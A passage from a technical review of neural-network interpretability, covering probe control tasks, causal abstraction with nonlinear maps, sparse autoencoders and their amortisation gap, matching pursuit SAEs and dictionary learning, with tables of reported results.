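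Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks store every concept in a direction of its own. The onion representation still fits h = Wf, however. If each feature is "symbol a at position j", its direction is a scaled copy of e_a, and the activation vector is approximately a sum of these directions. It is therefore an extreme case of a linear representation in which adding a vector can edit the sequence but no weighted sum of the activations can recover it.

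It is unclear how common such representations are. Csordás and colleagues found them only in small networks, on a task that requires reading a list in order, and did not test transformers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation vector. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed across all its occurrences. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

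| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000 hidden units raised the score on the real task by only 0.1 points but on the control task by more than 20, so the small gain may reflect a greater capacity to memorize. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units removed much of that capacity and barely lowered the score on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help. The linear probe also memorized a good deal.

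Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalizes a probe for its complexity and doesn't depend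 on careful tuning of the probe's size.

Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but a highly selective probe may still compute the feature itself. The XOR probe described earlier has only two hidden units, so it could memorize very little, yet it computes a feature that the layer does not store.

Controls can also detect other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 real probes at the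 main layers beat their controls, so they were using information beyond position. The average margin was about 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### When a map is flexible enough to fit any algorithm

One test of whether a probe merely computes its own answer is to intervene on the network, on the assumption that such a probe would not give control over it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test fails if the map used for the intervention is flexible enough.

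Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An invertible map φ rewrites the activation vector as a new list of coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. The test runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, applies the inverse of φ and runs the rest of the network. It succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give when the variable is copied in the same way.

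Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ is unrestricted, essentially any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activation vectors, and that every output can be produced from some activation vector at each layer. Under the first assumption, φ can identify the input from its activation vector, compute the algorithm's variable, and place it in the chosen coordinates. Under the second, the inverse of φ can supply a vector after a swap that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. φ and its inverse can therefore carry out the algorithm however the network itself solves the task.

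Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. The nonlinear maps reached 100% success even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the trained model, and as the model was trained, their success roughly followed its ability to do the task.

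This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues caution that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. In some cases even a linear map succeeded more often than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task too. Testing on a different kind of input is a better safeguard. The nonlinear maps failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

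The earlier interventions are less vulnerable to this problem. The nonlinear Othello probe was trained only to predict the board state, not on how the edits affected the network's moves. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps directly on whether the swaps produced the desired outputs. Csordás and colleagues also fitted their edits to the network's outputs, but allowed only one scaled vector per symbol and position, which gives the edits far less capacity to compute an answer.

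### Random networks make new features readable

Even a successful linear probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe recovers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that a single layer with random weights lets a linear probe detect whether both features in any given pair are active, provided that few features are active at once.

Suppose each neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the feature values, where the weights are random with mean 0 and variance 1. To read whether features 1 and 2 are both on, one averages the outputs of all neurons, using a readout weight of +1 for neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and −1 for those whose weights have opposite signs.

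If only feature 1 is on, the neurons' activations do not depend on their weights for feature 2, so the signs in the readout are effectively random and the average is close to 0. If both features are on, neurons whose two weights have the same sign tend to have larger sums and so contribute more to the average, which is about 0.23. Dividing the average by 0.23 gives a reading of about 1 when both features are on and about 0 otherwise. With 1,000 neurons and no other active features, the readings scatter by about 0.1.

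Other active features add noise, but for a fixed limit on their number, the width needed to keep the error below ε grows only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors in the number of features. The same neurons serve every pair, so with 1,000 features, one layer makes the "both on" value of all 499,500 pairs readable, even though no training has selected any of them. If the individual features are also linearly readable, so is the XOR of any pair, which equals f₁ + f₂ minus twice the "both on" reading. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* suggests that this could explain Samuel Marks's 2024 observation that linear probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts in language models.

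Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network tests for this effect. If the probe does equally well there, its success is little evidence of what training produced. The Othello probes did much better on the trained network than on the untrained copy. But a trained network also produces many combinations as by-products of the features it does use. These can be absent from the untrained copy, so the comparison cannot replace an intervention.

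## Sparse autoencoders and the limits of a one-pass encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of feature directions from activation vectors alone, without the labelled examples that probes need or the known directions that sparse coding needs. It also learns an encoder that estimates in a single pass how much of each direction a vector contains. Using a single pass reduces compute enough to make SAEs practical for large language models, but it makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

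### From activations to latents and back

An SAE for a layer of m neurons has p latents, usually many more than m. It processes an activation vector h in two steps:

z = σ(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b, takes p weighted sums using the rows of E, adds a constant to each, and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting list z is the sparse code, and each entry is the value of one latent. The reconstruction map then multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds up the results.

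Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

averaged over many activation vectors, where S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, such as the L1 norm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, add a third term that many designs use to keep every latent in use. The columns of D normally have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double the directions and halve the latents, which would lower an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

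SAEs differ mainly in how σ selects the active latents.

- **ReLU** keeps every positive sum. An L1 penalty usually accompanies it and, as in sparse coding, shrinks the values of active latents.
- **JumpReLU** leaves a sum unchanged if it exceeds the latent's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so it can remove weak readings without shrinking strong ones.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest sums and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, specifies that these are the largest values, not the largest magnitudes, so a strongly negative sum does not count.

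The table applies the three rules to four weighted sums, then to the same sums at half strength.

| Rule | Sums 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, −0.5 | Sums 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU after a constant of −0.4 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 | 1.2, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 1.2, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0 |

ReLU and JumpReLU act on each latent separately, so the number of active latents varies from input to input. TopK compares the latents with one another and keeps a fixed number of the largest. BatchTopK, a popular compromise, fixes only the average number of active latents per input across each training batch. After training, it typically uses a fixed threshold instead.

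An SAE is a nonlinear readout, because its encoder has the same form as the ReLU and threshold readouts discussed earlier, with learned weights. Only the map it uses to reconstruct activations from features is linear, apart from the constant b. The linear representation hypothesis is also about how features map to activations, so the encoder's failure to read a feature is not evidence against it.

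### Why one pass cannot recover every sparse code

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector, whereas an SAE trains one encoder and uses it for all of them. The resulting loss in accuracy is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap is never zero for an encoder that applies a linear map and then a ReLU to each latent separately. They assume that the layer has more features (n) than neurons, that up to k features can be active together, with k at least 2, and that the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, with a layer width of at least order k log(n/k). Under these conditions the activations contain enough information for sparse coding to recover the features, so the gap is due to the encoder.

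The proof uses the rank limit that also constrains linear probes. Suppose that features are nonnegative and that the SAE has one latent per feature. Since h = Wf, the encoder's weighted sums are Gf plus constants, where G = EW is an n-by-n matrix. As before, G has rank at most m.

Now suppose that the encoder is perfect. When features i and j are both active, the sum for latent i is

Gᵢᵢfᵢ + Gᵢⱼfⱼ + constant

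and the latent must output exactly fᵢ, whatever the value of fⱼ. Gᵢᵢ cannot be zero, or the latent would ignore its own feature. If Gᵢⱼ were not zero either, one could change fⱼ slightly and adjust fᵢ to keep the sum the same. The latent would then give the same output for two different values of fᵢ, so it would be wrong at least once. Gᵢⱼ must therefore be zero for every pair, which makes G a diagonal matrix with n nonzero entries. Such a matrix has rank n, but the rank of G is at most m, which is smaller.

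In this form, the argument covers JumpReLU and any other function that acts on each latent separately. It also covers TopK when at least two features are active. TopK compares latents to decide which to keep, but it outputs their weighted sums unchanged, so those outputs could be exact only if G had the same zeros.

The theorem needs two active features because a ReLU can sometimes recover a single one. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, G has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Its rank is 2, but a ReLU still reads any single active feature exactly.

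### Worst cases and typical inputs

Analyses from 2018 and 2019 showed that simple ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are consistent with the theorem because they make more assumptions and guarantee less. Some are local, meaning that they assume the encoder's weights start close to the true directions. They also assume that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and they guarantee recovery that is approximate or correct with high probability. The theorem requires exact values on every allowed pattern, including rare ones that interfere badly.

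Thresholds show the same contrast between typical patterns and worst cases. The theorem proves that the gap exists but does not give its size on real data.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, proved a related result about probabilities instead of exact values. They assume that each feature is independently on or off and that the activations contain noise. The best possible readout then computes the probability that a feature is on given h. No function of a single weighted sum gives this probability for every h if some other feature's direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to that feature's direction.

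Their example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. Rain also wets the roof. If the measurements leave it uncertain whether it rained, a wetter roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. If the measurements make it clear whether it rained, a slightly wetter roof adds no information, and only the lawn helps determine whether the sprinkler was on. The right weights for the two measurements therefore depend on the measurements, but an encoder's weights are fixed. The residual in ISTA has a role similar to explaining away.

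This result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, in which the other latents influence whether a latent is active.

### Measuring the gap on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 features in eight neurons and exactly three features active at a time. Eight neurons meet the basic requirement of 2k = 6 but fall short of the ten given by 2k ln(n/k), a rule of thumb from simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, so even a good solver given the true directions may make some mistakes.

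They compared four methods:

- an SAE with a one-pass encoder;
- a multilayer encoder, which adds hidden layers but keeps the linear reconstruction map;
- sparse coding, which learns a dictionary while solving for the code of each input;
- inference-time optimisation, which keeps the dictionary of a trained SAE but replaces its encoder with a solver.

To score a method, they match each latent with one feature and average the absolute correlation across the pairs. A perfect method scores 1. They compared the methods in three settings, which differ in the information the methods are given in advance.

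| Known in advance | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | SAE, multilayer encoders | The widest multilayer encoder scores about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| Feature directions | SAE, multilayer encoders, inference-time optimisation | Multilayer encoders score nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and inference-time optimisation scores highest |
| Neither | All four | Sparse coding scores over 10% higher than the other three, which end close together |

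The first setting best isolates the effect of the encoder's form, because training on the correct values removes any difficulty in learning the dictionary. All the multilayer encoders overtook the SAE after about the same total computation, whatever their width. The gap was slightly larger in a bigger version with 1,000 features, 200 neurons and 20 active features.

When neither the values nor the directions are known, the extra layers help less. Multilayer encoders learned the directions about 10% better than the SAE, but their latents were only slightly more accurate. In tests with other numbers of features and neurons, sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, while multilayer encoders and SAEs did about equally well. Inference-time optimisation also lost most of its advantage, presumably because it relied on the SAE's imperfect dictionary.

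The absolute scores are hard to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues drew the active values from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, but a ReLU latent cannot be negative. A latent that matched every positive value and output zero for the negative ones would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. The differences between the methods' scores are therefore more informative than how far the scores are from 1.

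Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, avoided this problem by using nonnegative features. They also worked at a more realistic scale, with 3,072 features in 768 neurons and about 60 features active at a time, and trained SAEs on a million examples. They then kept each trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. In the table, the correlation is between latents and true features, and R² measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

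| SAE | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, FISTA | R², encoder | R², FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.833 | 0.975 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| TopK | 0.862 | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.920 |

The learned directions were nearly correct in both cases, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the true ones, so these dictionaries could support much better codes than the encoders produced. With 12,288 features, the SAEs learned poor dictionaries, and solving for the codes hardly helped.

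### Encoders with more layers

A multilayer encoder still runs once per input, so it is a compromise between an SAE and a solver. Its layers can be ordinary hidden layers, or they can copy the steps of a sparse coding algorithm. LISTA (2010) turns each ISTA step into a layer and trains the matrices and thresholds that ISTA would derive from the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that 10 to 20 such layers match the accuracy of FISTA, which takes more than 100 steps.

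A powerful encoder might construct new features instead of recovering stored ones. For example, a probe with hidden layers, trained on labels, can compute the XOR of two stored features and be scored as correct. The reconstruction map partly guards against this in an SAE, because a latent lowers the reconstruction error only if adding its direction brings ĥ closer to h. A latent may still not match a single feature, since combinations of features can also help with reconstruction.

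O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the latents of stronger encoders are harder to interpret. They trained three methods on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each method used 16,896 latents to represent the 768-dimensional activations. The multilayer encoder had one hidden layer of 8,448 units, and sparse coding took 100 steps per batch.

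They then chose 500 latents at random from each method. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output words that its direction promotes or suppresses, and had the model write a short explanation. A second copy of the model used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating examples that were correctly predicted.

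| | SAE | Multilayer encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active latents per token | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Latents never active | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1 of explanations | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |
| Operations per activation vector | 52 million | 324 million | 5.2 billion |

The last row comes from applying their cost formulas to these sizes, with 100 solver steps for sparse coding. The multilayer encoder takes about six times as many operations as the SAE, and sparse coding takes about 100 times as many.

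These results count against the idea that only simple encoders give interpretable latents. They are weaker evidence that multilayer encoders recover more of the network's features. The explanations were based on each latent's strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to describe, and the test did not measure whether GPT-2 uses the latents. O'Neill and colleagues say that the multilayer encoder's advantage needs further investigation and that the sparse coding run was probably poorly tuned. They did not train TopK or JumpReLU SAEs for comparison.

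### Select, subtract, repeat

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which uses ordinary matching pursuit as its encoder and so has no separate encoder weights. Starting from the residual r = h − b, it selects the latent i whose direction dᵢ has the largest product with r, adds dᵢ·r to that latent's value, subtracts (dᵢ·r)dᵢ from r, and repeats. Unlike the classical algorithm, it also learns the dictionary, by gradient descent through all the steps. Each reading is a linear function of the current residual, but the residual depends on which latents were selected earlier, so the whole encoder is strongly nonlinear. MP-SAE resembles the probe that decoded sequences from recurrent networks by removing one symbol at a time.

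Each step makes the residual perpendicular to the direction just used, so the squared length of the residual falls by (dᵢ·r)². Running more steps therefore never makes the reconstruction worse, and users can choose the number of active latents after training. A TopK SAE lacks this property. Costa and colleagues found that its error rose sharply when they allowed more active latents than in training, using activations from a small language model trained on children's stories.

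Subtraction also lets the dictionary contain similar directions. In a one-pass encoder, two latents with similar directions both activate on the same part of h. An MP-SAE subtracts the part that the first latent explains, so little remains to activate the second. Costa and colleagues found that the directions in MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in other SAEs, but the directions active on any one input overlapped less.

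### Features arranged in a tree

Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog". Their artificial data contain 20 features. Eleven are top-level features, and three of these have three children each. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child is active at a time. On average, 1.36 features are active per input.

Feature hierarchies can cause a failure called feature absorption. Suppose a parent feature and its child both have strength 1.5 and orthogonal directions. An SAE with the true directions uses two latents, with a total value of 3. It could instead give the child's latent the direction halfway between the two features. That latent alone, with a value of 1.5√2 ≈ 2.1, then reconstructs both features, which is sparser and has a lower L1 penalty. But the parent's latent is now inactive when the child is present,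 so a latent for "animal" would not activate on a dog.

ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both learned directions of this kind, and so underestimated parents whenever a child was active. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input from the first few latents alone as well as from all of them, sometimes avoided absorption, but gave siblings opposing directions that the true features did not have. The MP-SAE's results depended on how similar the siblings' directions were:

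| Similarity between siblings | Result for the MP-SAE |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | Recovers the directions and the feature values |
| 0.6 | Keeps parents and children apart, but recovers the similarity of siblings only in part |
| 0.9 | Keeps the hierarchy, but uses one child per parent instead of distinguishing the siblings |

The data have 20 features in 20 dimensions, so a one-pass encoder with the right weights could read all of them perfectly. The MP-SAE's success is therefore not an example of the amortisation gap. The other SAEs failed because their training favoured a different dictionary. The MP-SAE also had an advantage in training because it could keep adding latents until the residual was small, while the others had to match the true average of 1.36 active latents. It therefore gained less from merging a parent with its child to save a latent.

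Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on four pretrained vision models, including CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. At the same number of active latents, the MP-SAE reconstructed every model's activations better than the other SAEs did. On CLIP, most latents of the other SAEs responded only to images or only to captions, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both. This may be because the MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or captions and leave the shared content for later steps. But CLIP's true features are unknown, so it is hard to say which set of latents is more accurate.

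A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), shows the order of the steps more directly. On images of handwritten digits, the first latents that the MP-SAE selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. With ten active latents, the MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of one-pass SAEs levelled off.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

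The MP-SAE has done less well on language models. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The MP-SAEs again reconstructed the activations best. But when Chanin trained classifiers on one or 16 latents to detect labelled concepts, those using MP-SAE latents were less accurate than those using BatchTopK or Matryoshka latents. The MP-SAEs also showed more feature absorption than the other SAEs, the opposite of the result on the artificial tree, possibly because these runs limited the number of steps, which favours merging features. Chanin suggests that a more flexible encoder is better at using absorption to improve reconstruction.

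Training was also much slower. Each matching pursuit step takes as much compute as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, and the steps must run one after another. Without a limit on steps, training could take more than 100 hours on one GPU, against about two hours for a comparable SAE. A limit of 300 to 400 steps cut this to about 24 hours, and using a fixed 85 steps made training more than three times faster still. Much of the training time goes to learning the dictionary. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) also uses matching pursuit but builds its dictionary by adding activation vectors that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 this way takes minutes instead of hours.

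Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark helps explain why better reconstruction does not bring better features. Its artificial data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies between them, and the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best but were poor at recovering the true directions and at detecting when features were active. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap between features, the MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well. When many overlapping directions are available, a flexible encoder can often find some combination that fits h, so training does less to make the directions correct.

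In the same benchmark, the best SAE detected features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, which also uses a single weighted sum and a cutoff for each feature, reached 0.974 when trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features. On these data, therefore, a one-pass readout can detect features very well, and most of the SAE's shortfall comes from having to learn without labels. Estimating feature values is harder than detecting features, as Choi and colleagues' improvement with FISTA shows.

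Better designs have since narrowed the gap in detection. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, raised the F1 score to 0.95 overnight. The learned directions still fell well short of fully matching the true ones.

### Iteration that also improves the features

A method that solves for the latents of each input can find better latents in a language model if it also learns the dictionary well. Vafaii and colleagues developed BeFOND, which treats each latent as on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that it is on. In each update, active latents lower the evidence for other latents whose directions overlap with theirs. BeFOND also rescales its dictionary updates so that it learns rare features about as fast as common ones.

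They compared it with other methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, giving each method 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens. One score is the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent to detect a labelled concept. The other measures whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes.

| Method | Single-latent accuracy | Selective change |
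|---|---|---|
| Best one-pass SAE on each test | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Iterative inference with ordinary dictionary updates | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |

BeFOND's advantage is small for detection and larger for selective change. The middle row is the most relevant to the amortisation gap because its method also solves for each input separately. That method uses 20 steps, compared with BeFOND's ten, yet scores below the one-pass SAEs on both tests. Iterative inference therefore does not guarantee better latents, and BeFOND's results probably depend on how it learns its dictionary as well as how it infers the codes.

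## Learning the feature directions from activations

Using a sparse coding solver on a trained network requires a dictionary of feature directions, W. Dictionary learning estimates W from activation vectors h. This is harder than finding the feature values f when W is known, because both W and f in h = Wf are unknown.

### Alternating between codes and directions

The classical method starts from a guess D, often a set of random directions of length 1, and alternates between two steps:

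1. Keep D fixed and solve the sparse coding problem for each activation vector, which gives a code z.
2. Keep the codes fixed and adjust D to reduce the total squared error ‖h − Dz‖², with every direction's length at most 1.

Each step on its own is a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but the result can still depend on the initial guess because the joint problem is not convex.

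Suppose two neurons store two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input contains one of them at strength 1, and each code may use only one latent. If the latents start at 30 and 120 degrees, the first better matches (1, 0) and the second better matches (0, 1). Step 2 aligns each latent with its matching input, so the dictionary is correct after one round. If the latents start at 10 and −20 degrees, the first better matches both inputs. The second latent never activates and step 2 leaves the first where it was, so the method makes no further progress.

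An SAE also has to find D, but gradient descent trains its directions and encoder together, so a poor encoder can lead to poor directions and vice versa.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without containing the right feature directions. Suppose the activations are Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions and f contains the feature values. For any invertible matrix M, Wf = (WM)(M⁻¹f), so the columns of WM reconstruct the same activations with different feature values.

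For example, suppose two neurons store four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with one feature active at a time. A ReLU autoencoder with these four directions reconstructs every input exactly, but so does one with all four directions rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated autoencoder represents h = (1, 0) with two latents of value 0.71, whose contributions add up to (1, 0). Only sparsity distinguishes the correct dictionary, which represents the same input with a single latent of value 1 instead of two that total 1.41.

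Even with the right directions, a perfect reconstruction can hide wrong feature values. If z is the estimate of f, then

‖h − ĥ‖² = ‖W(f − z)‖²

and any error that W maps to zero costs nothing. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two neurons. Feature 1 has its own neuron, and features 2 and 3 form an antipodal pair on the other. With values of 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and a ReLU autoencoder with the right directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but feature 2, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than feature 1. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. In feature vanishing, some active features disappear altogether: along three directions 120 degrees apart, the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0.

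Both examples are collisions because sparser patterns produce the same activation vectors. A different readout would therefore not reliably do better. But the same autoencoder also shrinks values that sparse coding can recover, as in the earlier example with values of 1, 0.4 and 0 along these three directions.

Shrinking stops mattering when features are so rare that hardly any input contains two of them. Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs fully recover the features only in this case. They derive that the transpose of W is an optimal encoder when the directions form antipodal pairs or polygons, and state that it is the only optimum (up to reordering) in the sparse limit when there are as many latents as features. Both results need further conditions, because the SAE they analyse has no sparsity penalty. The rotated dictionary above is a second optimum. For three directions 120 degrees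 apart, four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every activation vector exactly, while the true directions do not. The shrinking in the examples doesn't depend on these theorems.

Cui and colleagues propose reducing the problem by reweighting the reconstruction loss so that errors count for more on neurons that seem to carry fewer features. They use a neuron's variance to estimate roughly how many features it carries. On artificial data with relatively dense features, reweighting brought the latents closer to the true feature values, with about the same reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, explanations of the latents predicted their activity with about 80% accuracy on average, up from 76%. The Pythia test measures how easy the latents are to describe, so it can't show that they match the model's features more closely.

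### Feature combinations missing from training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested learned dictionaries on feature combinations that never occur in training. Linear probes tend to fail on such combinations because their training data doesn't penalize the interference that the combinations produce. The artificial data had between 50 and 10,000 features with values from 0 to 1, and ten were active at a time. Each feature had a random direction in a layer with fewer neurons than features but enough for sparse recovery.

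The task was to say whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. In training, feature 1 occurred only alongside features from the first half of the list, and in the test only alongside features from the second half. The comparison included:

- a linear probe on the raw activations
- ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs
- FISTA with the true directions
- FISTA with a dictionary that it learned by alternation

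To make the comparison fair, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the output of every method. They also measured the average correlation between each method's codes and the true feature values.

When FISTA used the true feature directions, its codes allowed about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task. The correlation was at least 0.95 at every size according to the paper's results section, but the conclusion gives 0.83.

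Up to 500 features, decoding with a learned dictionary was about 92% accurate on the withheld combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more features, the learned dictionary got worse and fell behind the probe. (In the conclusion, this limit is 1,000 features.) At 10,000 features, the correlation had fallen to about 0.3. It was nearly as low on familiar combinations as on new ones, which suggests that the directions were wrong and that new combinations added little difficulty. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

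The probe's accuracy can overstate how much a linear readout recovers. At 10,000 features, a probe trained on the one label in the task still did fairly well, but linear readouts trained on the true values of all the features had an average correlation of only 0.07.

### More data

In a separate experiment with 100 features in 47 neurons, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 100 to 100,000. The alternating method's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the withheld combinations was about 88%, against 68% for the linear probe. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU's correlation fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the number of examples increased.

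A simpler explanation for the failure at large sizes may be that each feature appeared in too few training examples. The experiment on scale used 5,000 training examples throughout, with ten active features in each. With 500 features, an average feature appears 100 times, the same as with 100 features and 1,000 examples, where the alternating method did very well. With 10,000 features, it appears only five times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning itself does not scale, but they varied the amount of data only for 100 features. With a larger training set, the alternating method might have worked for 10,000 features, though it would have needed more computation.

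### Replacing the encoder

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its one-pass encoder infers the feature values poorly. To find out which was responsible, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. In most cases this barely helped. The correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where dictionary learning worked. Tuning the sparsity penalty raised the SAE dictionaries' correlation somewhat, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features, but this was still far below the 0.95 possible with the true directions.

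This happened because the learned dictionaries were inaccurate. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35 for both the SAEs and the alternating method. The codes were also poor. ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents for ten true features, and only about 1% of those matched an active feature. TopK SAEs activated the right number of latents, but 97% of them were wrong.

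TopK was an exception when there were only 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using them reached a correlation of about 0.87 on the withheld combinations. A better solver can't correct a bad dictionary, but it is useful once the dictionary is good. This agrees with Choi and colleagues, who trained on a million examples, learned nearly correct directions and gained a lot from replacing the encoder.

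When the alternating method started from the TopK dictionary, it reached a correlation of 0.94 in five rounds instead of about 50. Both starting points led to the same final result.

A more powerful encoder still failed on new combinations of features. For three features in two neurons, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE an extra hidden layer of 256 units. It recovered the features almost perfectly on the combinations in its training data. But when features 1 and 3 occurred together for the first time, it encoded every input as one of the training combinations.

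### Results on language models

The true feature directions in real activations are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers could label texts using each method's output. The eight data sets covered tasks such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. The dictionaries had 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs.

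| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA codes with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

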